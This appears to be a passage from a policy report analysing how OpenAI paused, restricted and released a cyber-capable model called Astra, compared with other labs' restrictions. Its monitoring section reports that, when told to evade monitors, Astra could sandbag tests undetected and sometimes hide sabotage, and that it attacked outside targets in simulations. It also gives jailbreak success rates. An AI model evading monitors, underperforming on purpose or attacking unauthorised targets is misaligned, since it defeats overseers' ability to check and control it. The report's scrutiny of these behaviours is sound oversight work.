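OpenAI's framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, but OpenAI stopped only some of the work and continued the rest. The table draws on its posts of 7 August and 1 September and on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August.

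| Date | OpenAI's view of Astra | Work it stopped | Work it continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | No public finding | Some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks | Smaller-scale work after the pause |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Internal Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Astra work that met them |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Its largest planned training run, and many tasks it had not yet moved to safer systems | Smaller training runs and tests |
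| 28 August | May be Critical | Some small experimental runs | The large training run |
| 1 September | Critical, with sufficient safeguards | Some small experimental runs | Preparation for release |

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. The company told reporters that its new controls were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but it tied the pause to that incident in its September post. The pause is therefore poor evidence that the halt rule worked, since OpenAI would presumably have paused even if Astra had been weaker.

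On a literal reading, OpenAI never broke the rule. The halt applies once a model reaches Critical, and when OpenAI said that Astra had, it also said that the safeguards were ready. Until then it had found only that it could not rule Critical out. But Astra already had the ability before 1 September. If the rule depends on what a model can do, development should have stopped when the model crossed the threshold, or at least when OpenAI had good reason to think it had. In 2025, OpenAI had treated uncertainty as enough reason to apply its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, but with Astra it responded to uncertainty with tighter controls and a partial pause rather than a full halt.

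A full halt would not necessarily have been safer, because OpenAI needed to run Astra to test its safeguards and to keep training it to refuse harmful requests. Stopping the riskiest work first was sensible, but the framework required something simpler and stricter. A company that wants to keep working on safeguards during a halt should write that exception into the rule beforehand.

The restart on 28 August is the hardest part to defend. OpenAI resumed a large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it published either its classification or its case that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI says the run met new safety and security requirements, but it had written those requirements itself that month, and outsiders had no chance to examine them before the run resumed.

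OpenAI does not appear to have revised the framework or raised the threshold for Critical before releasing Astra. On 18 August it said only that it "will evolve" the document. The September classification used the same definition of Critical as the August warning, and OpenAI justified the release under the existing framework. It didn't need to raise the threshold, because the framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model with safeguards it judges sufficient.

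### What OpenAI released on 3 September

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its access programme. The public version used the same model, with safeguards intended to block such work.

The safeguards include trained refusals, classifiers and investigations of suspicious accounts. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from users OpenAI considers high-risk. In tests that used known jailbreak methods to ask for forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

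The share of requests that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try more than once, and if ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. The classifiers may also block answers that the model doesn't refuse to give, and repeated attempts may get the user banned. OpenAI needs these other layers because some requests still get past the refusals, so the refusal rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

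Another layer is meant to catch harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools for a customer, and the system can stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI estimated that, during training and testing, this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in this layer. When its staff told Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI says that these were adversarial tests and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol. The lower rate is somewhat reassuring, but the monitors exist mostly for the rare cases in which Astra does break the rules. AISI later found that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets in simulations.

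The restrictions also hindered legitimate users. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A hospital's security team, for example, would have to wait for access to Astra's strongest capabilities. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin defended the limits, saying that without suitable safeguards the same abilities could make attackers more effective.

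### The decisions compared

The table treats the two government interventions separately, because one took a released model offline and the other delayed a launch.

| Model | Who judged the capability | What they restricted | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, with tests by AISI | The whole model, to chosen partners | About nine weeks until a safeguarded model of the same class went on general release |
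| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US officials, on evidence they did not publish | All access by foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to cut off everyone | 19 days for Fable 5; Mythos 5 remained limited to trusted organisations afterwards |
| GPT-5.6 | US officials, who reportedly compared it to Mythos | The whole model, to customers they approved | About two weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, under its own framework | Some development, then advanced cyber work | 27 days from the warning to public release; advanced work stayed limited |

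Anthropic had no written cyber threshold and took the longest to release a public version. OpenAI had a detailed threshold and released Astra in less than half that time. Anthropic said in May that nobody had adequate safeguards. By September OpenAI could build on months of work on them, including its own for GPT-5.6, so its shorter wait doesn't mean that thresholds weaken restrictions. Still, OpenAI's threshold did more to explain its decision to outsiders than to determine how long it would wait.

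The public delays were all much shorter than the time open-source maintainers needed to fix what Mythos Preview had found. Limits on the most dangerous uses have lasted longer. On 6 October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a three-level access programme, through which security professionals can apply to use models such as Mythos 5.1 with fewer blocks. Six months after the first announcement, people without such approval could use models of the same class for most work, but still could not use the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's models.
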